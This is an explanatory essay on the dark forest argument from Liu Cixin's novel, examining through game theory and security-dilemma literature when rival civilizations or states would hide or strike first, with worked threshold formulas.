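# Hiding and striking first among rival civilizations and AI systems

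## The argument for hiding and striking first

The dark forest argument holds that intelligent rivals who cannot verify each other's intentions should hide, and should destroy any rival they find. It takes its name from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin and the sequel to *The Three-Body Problem*. The rivals in the novel are civilizations around different stars. Other writers have applied the same reasoning to states racing each other for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and to AI systems that face people or other AI systems. In astronomy, the argument is one of many proposed explanations for why nobody has found signs of intelligent life elsewhere in such a large, old galaxy.

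### The argument as the novel gives it

In *The Dark Forest, Prologue* (Liu, 2015), the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie suggests a new science called "cosmic sociology" to Luo Ji, an astronomer turned sociologist. She asks him to suppose that there are about as many civilizations as detectable stars. She argues that distance filters out the chaos inside each civilization, so a theorist can treat them as points and reason from axioms, as Euclid did. Her first axiom is that "survival is the primary need of civilization," and her second is that "civilization continuously grows and expands, but the total matter in the universe remains constant." She says he will also need two other ideas, the chain of suspicion and the technological explosion, but leaves without explaining either.

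Under the axioms, civilizations keep growing while the amount of matter stays fixed, so they have to compete for it, as Discover's *China's Dark Forest Answer to Star Wars Optimism* explains. But competitors can also trade or agree on a border, and Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* proves that the two axioms alone do not imply the dark forest, so the argument also needs the two further ideas.

Zhang (2024), in *The ‘Three-Body Problem’, the Imperative of Survival*, lays out the chain of suspicion, which is a regress. Civilization A cannot tell whether civilization B is benevolent or malicious. A also cannot tell whether B thinks A is benevolent, or whether B thinks that A thinks B is benevolent, and so on without end. So even if both are peaceful, each has to consider that the other might attack out of fear. Talking does not obviously help, because getting an answer from a star 50 light-years away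 takes at least a century, and a hostile civilization can send the same friendly answer as a peaceful one.

Being stronger does not keep a civilization safe, because a weaker rival may undergo what Liu calls a technological explosion, a jump in capability faster than others can observe or answer. An observer 50 light-years away sees its neighbor as it was 50 years ago, and a weapon launched today needs at least another 50 years to arrive. The neighbor therefore has at least a century to advance between the moment observed and the moment the weapon hits. In the last century, humans built the first nuclear weapon and the first electronic computer, and made the first spaceflight. A neighbor that looks harmless may be dangerous by the time a weapon reaches it, and a strong civilization that waits for better information may act too late.

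Luo Ji concludes that every civilization is an armed hunter in a dark forest, the image that gave the book its title. In Zhang's summary, the hunters must hide and shoot at the first sign of other life.

The plot then supports his theory. Luo Ji broadcasts the position of a star, and, according to SuperSummary, news later arrives that somebody has destroyed it. He then holds off the Trisolarans, the aliens invading Earth, by threatening to broadcast the position of their home world, which would expose Earth as well. The threat works only if unknown hunters really do attack any world whose position is revealed. But the long truce it produces is a little awkward for the theory, because the two civilizations have found each other and have every reason to be suspicious.

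The novel's best small-scale example of the argument involves only humans. Five warships, each with some 2,000 people aboard, escape a lost battle into deep space without enough supplies for everyone. As Zhang retells it, the commanders come to see that attacking the others gives them the best chance of survival, and that the other commanders can see this too. One ship fires a few seconds before its target would have fired. These crews share a language and a history, can talk without delay, and have roughly equal technology. Scarcity and suspicion alone lead them to attack, which suggests that the technological explosion supports the argument separately and that some versions don't need it.

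Zhang also notes that Luo Ji's theory closely resembles neorealism, the school of international relations, associated with Kenneth Waltz, that explains the behavior of states by their need to survive and their uncertainty about each other's intentions. In both theories, what happens inside each state or civilization is irrelevant. Readers have drawn similar parallels. In a thread on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, the most popular answers all compare Earth to China and Trisolaris to the United States. Zhang thinks nobody should take one of the most pessimistic pictures of the universe in fiction as a guide to social reality, and a plot in which the theory proves correct is indeed no evidence for it.

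### Two claims that need separate support

The hunter image combines two policies that address different problems, hiding and destroying whoever you find, and a reader convinced of one can easily accept the other without a separate argument. Concealment means anything that lowers the chance that a rival learns of your existence, location or capability, and it applies to rivals who have not found you. Destruction applies to a rival you have located, meaning one you know enough about to attack.

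The case for hiding can rest on modest assumptions: some civilization would attack others it finds, making noise raises the chance that it finds you, and the loss from an attack would outweigh the benefits of friendly contact. The case would hold even if most of the galaxy were peaceful. But it also assumes that hiding is possible, and Noahpinion's *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* objects that Liu relies on an unstated technological assumption that civilizations start out hidden from each other.

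The case for destroying others requires much more than the case for hiding. The strike has to work, or at least leave the target unable to answer, and the danger it removes has to be larger than the danger it creates. Others may also see the strike, which would reveal an attacker that had been hiding. The economist Robin Hanson saw this problem twelve years before Liu's novel came out. In *low profile*, a post to an internet mailing list, Hanson (1996) noted that a newly visible civilization might be a lure that lets someone else find and destroy whoever comes to attack it. If there are many hunters, each could also leave the attack to another rather than spend the resources and take the risk itself. If nobody attacks the newcomer for a while, that may only mean that several others have sent probes to lie in wait for the attacker.

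Hanson tentatively concluded that a civilization does best to expand as aggressively as possible instead of hiding or striking first. By the time an enemy reached any one system, its owners would already have turned it into a billion probes or more. He called this an intuition and wanted a simulation to check it. I would not put much weight on his conclusion, but it shows that someone can start from the same fears as Luo Ji and recommend expanding conspicuously.

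### The silence that the argument is meant to explain

In 1950, at the Los Alamos laboratory, the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) gives a recent calculation by the astronomer Jason Wright that probes spreading from star to star no faster than the Voyager spacecraft could have reached every star in the galaxy within 2 billion years. Ships traveling close to the speed of light would need only about 150,000 years. Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so if technological civilizations are common, and even one of them spread, its machines should have been here long ago, and radio telescopes should have picked up something by now. The Fermi paradox is the mismatch between that expectation and the lack of evidence.

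Universal hiding would explain the silence, but explanations of this type must hold for nearly every civilization. The astronomer and novelist David Brin calls this difficulty the principle of non-exclusiveness: alien species will not all behave alike, so a habit that most of them share does not explain the silence of the rest. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) makes the same point about the idea that other civilizations annihilate themselves, observing that if only 99% of them did so, the paradox would hardly shrink.

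The dark forest has a partial reply that other explanations lack. Its hunters remove any civilization too careless or too friendly to hide, so the exceptions do not last long enough to spoil the pattern. This works only if the hunters are numerous, quick and thorough, so the explanation still requires reliability, now from the hunters.

The silence may also need no explanation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* concludes that, once the scientific uncertainties are treated properly, it is not unlikely that humanity is alone in the galaxy, or even in the observable universe. If that is right, the silence gives the dark forest argument very little support, and the argument would have to depend on its reasoning about rivals. That reasoning is also the only part that applies to states and AI systems.

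### Earlier versions

The argument's oldest forerunner is a work of political theory, Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), which describes people living without a common power to keep them in check. Each has reason to fear the others, and that fear gives even people who would be content with what they have a reason to attack first. Ou compares this theory with the one about civilizations and finds the same elements in both, except for the way out. Hobbes's people can set up a sovereign who punishes aggressors, but civilizations that are light-years apart and unable to verify what the others say have no obvious way to do the same.

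Science fiction writers had the idea well before Liu. *Where to Search For Life* (2026) traces the forest comparison back as far as Murray Leinster in 1945. The paper's premises include precognition and it is best read as a joke, but its references are good. In 1963 Fred Saberhagen began writing stories about Berserkers, self-reproducing machines that roam the galaxy destroying life. Scientists borrowed the name for the Berserker hypothesis, the proposal that we detect no alien signals because such machines have destroyed the civilizations that might have sent them.

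Brin (1983) considered such scenarios in *The Great Silence*, a long scientific review of the paradox. He reasoned that interstellar settlement seems possible at speeds well below that of light, so space-faring species or their machines ought to pervade the galaxy. He took deadly probes seriously among the candidate explanations because a single release, anywhere, could set the conditions for the whole galaxy. In *Xenology*, an essay for general readers, Brin describes an accidental version, in which some civilization releases the machines by mistake, and a deliberate one, which he credits to the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford. In Benford's version, a paranoid species fills the galaxy with probes that wait for new radio traffic, home in on it and bomb the source. Brin adds that it is too late to call back the old television broadcasts already spreading from Earth.

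Benford's version is easy to confuse with Liu's, but *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) distinguishes them by strategy. In a dark forest, living civilizations hide, while under the Berserker hypothesis, probes systematically seek out and neutralize potential enemies. Anders Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong argued against the Berserker hypothesis in 2013, on the grounds that probes able to wipe out civilizations elsewhere would very probably have destroyed humanity too. A later model treated killer probes as predators and other probes as prey. According to a passage reposted in Fourmilab's *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes* (2021), so many prey can survive across the galaxy that predation does not solve the Fermi paradox.

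Greg Bear's novel *The Forge of God* (1987) contains almost all of the dark forest argument. One character compares humanity to birds that have chirped in a tree for a century, wondering why no other birds answer. The others are silent because the sky is full of hawks. *The Killing Star* (1995), by Charles Pellegrino and George Zebrowski, comes closest to Liu's axiomatic form. Its characters reduce what they know to "three simple laws of alien behavior", which a reader copied out in *It's a bad, bad world out there*, a post to a mailing list on starship design. The first law is that the aliens will put their own survival above ours, and the second is that no species gets to the top by being meek. The third, which is the same idea as the chain of suspicion, is that the aliens will assume the first two laws are true of us.

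### Pre-emptive and preventive attacks

An attacker that strikes a rival first is acting pre-emptively if it expects the rival to attack soon, and preventively if it expects the rival to become too strong later. The warships in Liu's novel strike pre-emptively, since each commander expects fire within moments. A hunter that destroys a planet which has only just discovered radio is acting preventively, since the planet cannot yet hurt it.

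Of Liu's two auxiliary ideas, the chain of suspicion is mostly a reason for pre-emption, and the technological explosion is mostly a reason for prevention. If A could somehow prove to B that it has no plan to attack, B would lose its motive for pre-emption but might keep its motive for prevention. B would still have to worry about what A will want in a thousand years, when A may be far stronger, because A cannot bind its descendants today.

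### A small game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, gives a way to test whether mutual fear forces a fight. Suppose A and B have located each other, and each must choose whether to hold fire or strike without knowing the other's choice. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. In each cell of this table, A's payoff comes first.

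| | B holds | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A strikes** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both players stay peaceful, each gets 4. A player that strikes a peaceful rival survives but uses up resources in the attack and loses a possible partner, so it gets 3. Its victim gets 0. If both strike, both are damaged and each gets 2. The numbers are invented, and only their pattern matters.

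An *equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. This game has two, one in which both players hold fire and one in which both strike. A player that switches alone drops from 4 to 3 in the first and from 2 to 0 in the second. Both sides do better in peace, but if each expects the other to strike, striking is its best choice. Game theorists call this pattern a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Holding fire corresponds to waiting for the stag.

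If A has no idea what B will do and assigns each choice an even chance, A's average payoff is (4 + 0)/2 = 2 from holding and (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 from striking. This makes mutual striking the *risk-dominant* equilibrium, the one whose action is the better reply when a player thinks the other side is equally likely to choose either action. More generally, if *r* is the probability that B strikes, the expected payoff is 4(1 − *r*) from holding and 3(1 − *r*) + 2*r* from striking, so striking is better whenever *r* is above one third. A can therefore have reason to strike without thinking an attack is likely, as long as it finds one fairly plausible and knows that B is making the same calculation.

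Two players who would both prefer peace can end up at war this way. This is called a Hobbesian trap, and the economist Thomas Schelling described its mechanism during the Cold War as "the reciprocal fear of surprise attack". Dam (2026) reports in *First Attack, Final Offensive* that in 2018 Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis applied a two-player Cold War game, in which war is the risk-dominant equilibrium, to first contact with aliens. They warned that a lack of communication could lead the players into the trap.

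The trap depends on the payoffs, though. Suppose that attacking lowers the attacker's payoff by one more point, so that the striker's 3 becomes 2 and the payoff for mutual war becomes 1. There are still two equilibria, but striking is now the better choice only when *r* is above two thirds, and at even odds holding is safer. The lower payoff for attacking is enough to produce this change, even if neither side has become kinder or easier to read.

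The preventive motive has a more drastic effect, which is that peace stops being an equilibrium. If a rival left alone will outgrow you, mutual peace in the first table might be worth 2 instead of 4. Striking a peaceful rival then earns 3 against 2 for holding, and striking a hostile one still earns 2 against 0, so striking is better whatever the other side does. A defender of the dark forest who says that one *must* strike needs something like this second game, because the chain of suspicion by itself gives only the first, in which two peaceful players who trust each other a little can stay at peace.

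Both games assume that each side has located the other, but a hunter who has found someone may not have been noticed. They also leave out onlookers.

### What could count as evidence

In the prologue, Luo Ji objects that "surveys and experiments aren't really possible," and Ye Wenjie replies that his results will be purely theoretical. She was nearly right about alien civilizations, since ours is the only civilization we know of.

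Mathematical models can show exactly which assumptions lead to hiding or to striking, and at what point a small change reverses the answer, but not whether the assumptions are true. Ou had a computer program check his proofs line by line, and he says this guarantees only that his conclusions follow from his premises. Modelers also decide which players to include. Of the sixteen treatments of the decision to strike that Dam examined, ten fix the set of players in advance.

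The simulation Hanson wanted in 1996 can model situations involving many civilizations, delayed signals and strategies that spread when the civilizations using them survive, which are too hard to solve with algebra. Its weakness is that the results depend on settings someone has to choose. If a result appears only when attacks take few resources and are invisible, it applies only to attacks of that kind.

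Experiments can have people or language models play a game like the one above and record whether fear alone makes them strike. This tests the psychological assumptions in the theoretical models. However, the stakes in a laboratory, such as a few dollars, are far smaller than the loss of a planet.

Historians of war can study how often states have attacked because they feared being attacked or feared a rival's growth. But states know who their neighbors are, can exchange messages within minutes, and usually survive defeat. Where the record shows restraint, a defender of the dark forest argument can reply that these conditions made it possible.

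Telescopes can help test only the cosmic version of the argument, and a detection would be far more informative than silence. Silence fits the dark forest, but it fits an empty galaxy equally well, and also a galaxy whose inhabitants die young or have agreed to leave us alone. Finding even one civilization that had been easy to detect for thousands of years, within easy reach of others, and was still there would be very hard to reconcile with the dark forest.

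## When fear makes striking first the safer choice

In a stag hunt, a player strikes once it thinks the other side is likely enough to strike. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether two players who both want peace could reach that point when each starts with only a small chance of being attacked. Each step in the chain of suspicion would add to that chance, producing a "multiplier" effect. He tried to build an explicit model in which this happens to two rational players who understand their predicament.

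The initial chance of an attack can arise without malice. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) notes that governments decide about war on incomplete evidence and through many people who judge the enemy differently, so a country can get into a major war through a false alarm, panic or a mechanical failure. He adds that reducing the danger of false alarms below some level may create worse dangers. Even a rival that everybody agrees is friendly therefore has some chance of attacking, which the multiplier can then increase.

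The political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, describes the same spiral among states. A hunter who voices doubts about the others makes them doubt him, which gives everyone more reason to give up on the stag. Jervis then asks why we are not all dead. Much of his answer is that states are less vulnerable than people. A state that can survive a surprise attack can wait to see what its rival does instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign of danger. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could watch disturbances on the Continent fairly calmly from its island. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would already have been in grave danger by the time an aggressor showed its intentions. So Austria claimed a right to interfere in its neighbors' internal affairs, and Britain rejected the idea.

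Jervis thinks cooperation is easiest when defending is easier than attacking, or when neither side can protect itself but each deters the other. Cooperation is not much easier when one state is safe because it is stronger than everyone else, since its neighbors then have more to fear.

Liu's civilizations are far more fragile than states, because one strike can end them. Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* gives a formula for how reliable strikes must be before fear makes striking first the safer choice. Ou published the paper on his own website in April 2026 and revised it heavily that September.

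### What the axioms leave out

Ou shows that survival and finite resources are not enough to make rivals strike by keeping both axioms and finding four cases in which rivals stay at peace. In one, each side can verify that the other will not strike, so waiting is better than striking. In another, strikes never succeed, so nobody has a reason to launch one. In a third, an enforcer punishes attackers, and it does not have to be very reliable. If strikes destroy their targets with probability *q*, waiting is better whatever the other side does, as long as the enforcer adds at least *q*² to an attacker's chance of destruction. When *q* is 0.7, that is 49 percentage points.

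The remaining case is frequent contact, where each side can threaten to answer any attack by attacking in every later round. Suppose, for illustration, that a round of peace is worth 3, striking a peaceful neighbor is worth 4, and a round of war is worth 1. Under Ou's condition, peace can hold if each side values the next round at least (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third, as much as the present one. If a round takes as long as a message and its reply, a civilization that discounts the future by 1% a year could keep the peace with neighbors up to about 55 light-years away. At 0.1% a year the limit is about 550 light-years, so distance is much less of an obstacle to cooperation between very patient civilizations.

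Ou adds five conditions to rule these cases out:

1. Nobody can enforce agreements between civilizations.
2. No message changes the estimate of whether its sender is hostile.
3. Nothing travels faster than light, so checking on a neighbor takes a very long time.
4. A civilization's capability can jump, within one exchange of messages, to any level at all.
5. Under some circumstances, striking first improves the attacker's chance of survival.

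The second condition is Ou's version of the chain of suspicion, and the fourth is the technological explosion. The fourth is a stronger condition than it may look, because Ou models growth with a random term, and if that term has a maximum, a civilization that starts far enough behind cannot catch up within the time allowed. The fifth condition requires only that such circumstances exist, so it does not assume the conclusion. The rest of the work is to find them.

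Ou's formal model doesn't include Liu's axiom about finite matter. Ou thinks competition for resources probably makes neighbors more dangerous, but he proves nothing about it.

### The strike threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a neighbor is hostile now, and γ the probability that a peaceful neighbor turns into a lethal threat before anyone can check. Together they give the *base threat*, the probability that the neighbor will strike whatever one does:

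π = 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − γ)

If *p* and γ are both 5%, π is just under 10%. Ou himself questions counting γ as part of the base threat, because doing so assumes that a neighbor that becomes able to destroy others through a technological explosion would also be willing to. Without that assumption, a galaxy with no hostile civilizations would have a base threat of zero.

Now suppose two civilizations have located each other. Let *r* be the probability that the other side strikes, *M* the loss from extinction and *K* the cost of making a strike. A civilization that waits dies if its rival strikes and the strike succeeds:

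payoff from waiting = −*rqM*

A civilization that strikes is safe if its strike succeeds. If the strike fails, which happens with probability 1 − *q*, the target learns who attacked it and strikes back, again succeeding with probability *q*:

payoff from striking = −(1 − *q*)*qM* − *K*

Striking is better when *rqM* is larger than (1 − *q*)*qM* + *K*. Dividing both sides by *qM* gives the threshold *r*\*:

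*r* > *r*\* = 1 − *q* + *K*/(*qM*)

Suppose the base threat is 0.1 and the drawbacks of striking are negligible compared with extinction. If all peaceful civilizations hold fire, *r* is 0.1, and if they all strike, *r* is 1. If a civilization has no idea whether a peaceful rival would strike and assigns even odds, *r* is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. The table gives the better choice in each case.

| Strike success *q* | Threshold *r*\* | Peaceful rivals hold fire (*r* = 0.1) | Even odds (*r* = 0.55) | Peaceful rivals strike (*r* = 1) |
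|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.6 | wait | wait | strike |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | wait | strike | strike |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | strike | strike | strike |

Peace and war are both equilibria at *q* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.7, but peace is risk-dominant at 0.4 and war at 0.7. The switch happens at *q* = 0.45, or (1 − π)/2 in general. Above *q* = 0.9, peace is no longer an equilibrium.

Striking first is safer only if peaceful rivals are likely enough to strike too. At *q* = 0.7, a civilization that strikes has a 21% chance of extinction. A civilization that waits has a 38.5% chance if peaceful rivals are as likely to strike as not. If they don't strike, its chance is only 7%, a third of the risk of striking.

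An attacker risks extinction too, so the severity of extinction does not justify a strike on any suspicion at all. In the formula, *M* appears in both payoffs and cancels everywhere except in the cost term. Making *M* larger can therefore lower the threshold only as far as 1 − *q*. The cost of a strike has to be huge to make much difference. At *q* = 0.7, it would have to exceed 17.5% of *M* before restraint became the safer choice.

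*Reconstructing the Dark Forest as a Bayesian Game* (Tan, 2026), a preprint about a two-player model, has a threshold that looks quite different from Ou's. As Dam reports it, a civilization strikes when μ is at least *C*/*D*. Presumably μ is its belief that the other side is dangerous, *C* is what it loses by striking, and *D* is the damage that striking prevents. If *C* stays fixed while *D* grows, the threshold falls toward zero and the argument from enormous stakes works after all. But if *C* includes the danger of return fire, so that it equals *K* + (1 − *q*)*qM*, and *D* equals *qM*, then *C*/*D* is exactly Ou's threshold. The argument therefore depends on whether a failed strike puts the attacker's own survival at risk.

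In Ou's formula, *q* measures both how well a civilization attacks and how easily it dies. Jervis's point about vulnerability is a reason to separate the two. Suppose A's strikes on B still succeed with probability 0.7, but A has spread out and fortified itself, so B's strikes on A succeed with probability 0.4. If costs are negligible, A's own threshold stays at 0.3, because being harder to kill reduces both of A's possible losses by the same proportion. B's threshold rises from 0.3 to 0.6. A's defenses therefore give A less reason to strike mainly because they give B less reason to strike.

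### Where the chain of suspicion stops

Ou's formula can also test the multiplier. A simple model assumes that a peaceful rival strikes out of fear with a probability equal to its current estimate of the danger. Each round of suspicion turns an estimate *r* into π + (1 − π)*r*, where π is the base threat. Starting from a base threat of 0.1, the estimates go 0.19, 0.27, 0.34, and pass 0.99 after 43 rounds. With any base threat above zero, the estimate eventually approaches certainty. Ou's post originally claimed this as a general result, but his September revision withdrew it.

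A civilization that thinks its rival is 19% likely to strike compares that 19% with its threshold and then either strikes or doesn't. The formula mistakenly treats the 19% as the civilization's own probability of striking. The *r* in the formula should instead be *F*(*r*), the share of peaceful civilizations whose thresholds are below *r*. If they all have a threshold of 0.3, a base threat of 0.1 makes none of them strike, and the estimate stays at 0.1 through every further round of "I fear that you fear." If they all have a threshold of 0.05, the same base threat makes all of them strike at once.

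Suppose 20% of peaceful civilizations are nervous and have a threshold of 0.05, while the rest have a threshold of 0.3. The nervous ones strike, which raises the estimate to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. That is just short of 0.3, so the chain stops. If 25% are nervous, the estimate reaches 0.325, which passes everyone else's threshold and makes war certain. The tipping point is about 22%. The simple version of the chain needs thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that some civilization is always just nervous enough to strike next. Neither Liu's axioms nor Ou's conditions imply such a spread.

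Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, show that a chain of this kind can continue without a stopping point. Two countries decide whether to acquire new weapons, and each knows its own inclination to arm but not the other's. Nearly all types of country would prefer that neither side arms, but would arm if they expected the other to. A few types arm no matter what. For some distributions of these types, the only equilibrium is a certain arms race, because the few aggressive types frighten the most nervous peaceful types into arming, which frightens the next most nervous, until every type arms.

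Their model also has an equilibrium, excluded by Ou's conditions, in which an arms race almost never happens. It exists if the countries can send each other messages that don't directly affect their payoffs before deciding, and if unconditional aggressors are rare enough. Ou assumes that such messages are worthless. Ou's argument depends heavily on that assumption, and a believer in the dark forest has to defend it separately.

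### What the machine checked

Ou wrote his formal claims in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones. This is valuable for a blog post, which no referee has to approve. A reader who accepts Ou's payoffs need not worry that he derived the threshold incorrectly.

Lean confirms that the simple recurrence in the chain of suspicion climbs to certainty, but the recurrence does not describe frightened civilizations. Ou acknowledges that Lean does not check whether a formal statement means the same as the English sentence beside it. Nor does it test the choices built into the model, such as having only two civilizations in the main argument.

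### Strikes that cross in flight

One of those choices is to leave *r* out of the payoff from striking, so a civilization that strikes faces the same danger whether or not its rival was about to attack. That is correct only if the strike lands before the rival launches, because destroying a rival's home world does not stop a weapon that has already left it.

Suppose instead that the strikes always cross in flight, and that each side fires at most once. If the rival attacks, the civilization dies with probability *q* whether or not it has fired. If the rival was not going to attack, firing still risks a failed strike and a reply. Firing therefore only adds to the danger, and a civilization that cares only about its own survival has no reason to do it. With *q* = 0.7 and even odds that the rival is peaceful, a striker's chance of extinction is 21% under Ou's formula but about 48% with crossing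 strikes, compared with 38.5% for waiting.

Most real cases would lie somewhere between. Let *s* be the probability that a strike lands in time to stop a rival that intends to attack. With negligible costs, the threshold becomes

*r*\* = (1 − *q*)/(1 − *q* + *sq*)

The threshold reduces to Ou's 1 − *q* when *s* is 1. At *q* = 0.7, lowering *s* from 1 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.46, and war is still risk-dominant. Peace becomes risk-dominant once *s* falls below about 0.35. War remains an equilibrium whenever *s* is above zero, so two sides that are sure of being attacked could still fire.

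Between stars, *s* could be very small. If two civilizations 50 light-years apart discover each other at about the same time, a weapon fired by one takes at least 50 years to reach the other, and it can prevent an attack only if the other has still not fired by then. If only one has found the other, it has time to strike first. But a rival cannot be about to attack a civilization it has not located, so the only remaining motive is preventive, the fear of what the rival may do later. The pre-emptive argument fits Liu's five warships, which can hit each other within moments, much better than it fits civilizations around different stars. If each rival had several weapons, some of the pre-emptive motive would return, since a strike too late to stop the first shot may still stop the next one.

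A target can also retaliate after a successful strike. Cold War strategists, notably Schelling, wanted nuclear powers to protect the weapons they kept for retaliation, for example in underground silos and submarines. In Ou's model, the attacker faces retaliation only when its strike fails. If a destroyed target could still fire back half the time, the threshold at *q* = 0.7 would be 0.65 instead of 0.3, even with strikes that always land in time, and peace would be risk-dominant.

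### Why a little uncertainty selects the safer bet

Peace is better for both sides at *q* = 0.7, and nothing obviously forces a civilization to assign even odds to what its rival will do, as risk dominance assumes. In 1993, the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme gave a reason to expect war anyway, using what game theorists now call a *global game*, in which each player sees the payoffs with a small error.

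Suppose each civilization has only an estimate of *q*, a little too high or too low, and the two errors are independent. The base threat is still 0.1 and costs are negligible. A civilization whose estimate is above 0.9 strikes no matter what it expects from peaceful rivals, because the base threat alone exceeds its threshold. A civilization whose estimate is 0.89 knows that its rival's estimate is about as likely to be higher as lower, so there is roughly an even chance that the rival is in the range where it would certainly strike. That puts *r* near 0.55, while the threshold at 0.89 is only 0.11, so this civilization strikes as well. A civilization at 0.88 can then reason the same way about rivals at 0.89 or higher, and so on downward. This reasoning stops at 0.45, where the threshold has risen to 0.55 and equals *r*.

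The same reasoning works from the other end. When strikes almost never succeed, even a small downside to striking makes waiting better whatever the rival does. A civilization with a slightly higher estimate thinks there is about an even chance that its rival will wait, so it waits too, and this continues upward until it also reaches 0.45. The only pattern of behavior left is to strike when the estimate is above 0.45 and wait when it is below. The argument uses even odds because that is what a civilization exactly at the boundary should believe.

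At *q* = 0.7, a tiny doubt about how well weapons work removes the peaceful equilibrium, even though nobody doubts that peace would be better. At *q* = 0.4, the same doubt removes the war equilibrium. The result requires each player to follow the whole sequence of steps and expect the other to follow it too. Both must also consider the extreme cases possible, since the reasoning starts from them.

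Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2010), in *Conflict and Deterrence Under Strategic Risk*, reach a similar condition for two armed groups. Dam quotes their result that the groups can sustain peace only if peace is the risk-dominant equilibrium. In their model, more weapons always make peace easier to keep if both groups know the payoffs exactly, but can make it harder if the groups' information differs slightly. They also find that the promise of outside intervention, even if it would come late, helps keep the peace when fear is the main motive for attacking. Ou's civilizations don't have that option, because nobody can rescue them after they are destroyed.

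### Rivals who cannot talk

Ou assumes that civilizations can read each other's messages but have no reason to believe them. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, doubt that civilizations could read them at all. Advocates of Active SETI, the deliberate sending of signals to possible extraterrestrial civilizations, assume that each side could decode and translate the other's signals. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis reply that, according to the most influential research program in the philosophy of language, an utterance gets its meaning from how speakers use it in a context. People can learn an unknown language, but only by interacting with its speakers and watching what they do when they say things. A radio message from another star arrives without that context, and replies take too long for a conversation, so exchanging signals alone would not amount to communication.

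They base their warning about a Hobbesian trap on this argument, and it leads them to call interstellar contact an underestimated threat to human survival. They also call the location of any alien civilization an information hazard, meaning knowledge that is dangerous to spread, because anyone who had it could contact the aliens fairly easily.

The argument about language gives an independent reason to accept Ou's second condition, but it does not by itself make striking the safer choice. If strikes succeed only 40% of the time and the base threat is 0.1, two species that never understand each other's messages should still hold fire. The conclusion that war is risk-dominant comes from the payoffs, and Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis used an informal argument to carry theirs over from the Cold War game. Nobody knows whether interstellar weapons would work well enough to support that conclusion.

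In a passage that Dam quotes, they caution that it "might be premature" to conclude that humanity ought to strike first. Jebari later went further with Asker in *Saved by the Dark Forest* (2024). They argue that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that there are many more, and that something has kept them from attacking us.

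## When hiding beats being found, and whether peaceful intent can be shown

A civilization that nobody has located faces a simpler decision than two rivals who have found each other. It can reveal itself or hide, and it doesn't have to guess what a frightened opponent is about to do. Ou's *Dark Forest Theory* gives a condition under which hiding is better.

### The condition for hiding

Let *d*₁ be the probability that others detect a civilization that reveals itself, and *d*₀ the lower probability that they detect one that hides. An undetected civilization has extinction risk ρ₀, and detection adds ρ. As before, *M* is the loss from extinction. *B* is the expected benefit of being known to others, such as trade or shared knowledge, and *C* is the cost of hiding.

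payoff from revealing = −(ρ₀ + *d*₁ρ)*M* + *B*

payoff from hiding = −(ρ₀ + *d*₀ρ)*M* − *C*

The background risk ρ₀ is the same in both lines, so it drops out. Hiding is better when

(*d*₁ − *d*₀)ρ*M* > *B* + *C*

Suppose others have a 0.01 chance of detecting a civilization that broadcasts and a 0.001 chance of detecting one that keeps quiet. Suppose also that one in ten of those who might find it is hostile and that strikes succeed 70% of the time, so detection adds 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 to the risk of extinction. The left side is then (0.01 − 0.001) × 0.07 × *M*, or 0.00063*M*. Hiding is better only if its cost plus the benefit of contact is less than that, or about 1/1,600 of what the civilization would lose by dying out.

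That threshold is harder for contact to meet than it may seem, because *B* is an average over all cases, and in nearly all of them nobody notices the broadcast. If the benefits come only from being detected, broadcasting adds them in just 0.9% of cases. Leaving aside the burden of hiding, contact would then have to be worth more than 7% of *M* when it happened.

Hiding can make sense even when striking does not. As the last section showed, peaceful rivals who have detected each other do better not to attack when strikes succeed only 40% of the time. Detection still adds 0.04 to the risk of extinction, because the hostile tenth of civilizations attack anyway, so the limit falls only to 0.00036*M*. If peaceful civilizations also destroyed everyone they found, ρ would be 0.7 and the limit would be 0.0063*M*, ten times the original figure.

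If Noahpinion is right to doubt that civilizations start out hidden, *d*₁ and *d*₀ might be nearly equal in this notation, which would bring the left side close to zero. Hiding also helps less over longer periods. If the detection chances in the example are per century, others take 10,000 years on average to find the broadcaster and 100,000 to find the hider. The extra 90,000 years are well worth having, but a civilization that plans to last for millions of years should expect somebody to find it whether or not it hides.

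Growth makes this worse. A commenter on *Dark Forest Theories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that humanity will probably eventually build something very visible, such as a Dyson swarm, a huge number of solar collectors around the Sun. A civilization that wants to stay hidden has to give up such projects, so its *C* includes most of its future growth. Under Liu's second axiom, civilizations expand continuously, so his hunters must somehow expand without anybody noticing.

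### How large the loss has to be

Ou proves that for any fixed *B* and *C*, a large enough *M* makes hiding better, even if broadcasting raises the chance of detection only slightly. Raising *M* always favors hiding because it multiplies only the danger here, whereas in the striking game it appeared in both payoffs and mostly canceled out.

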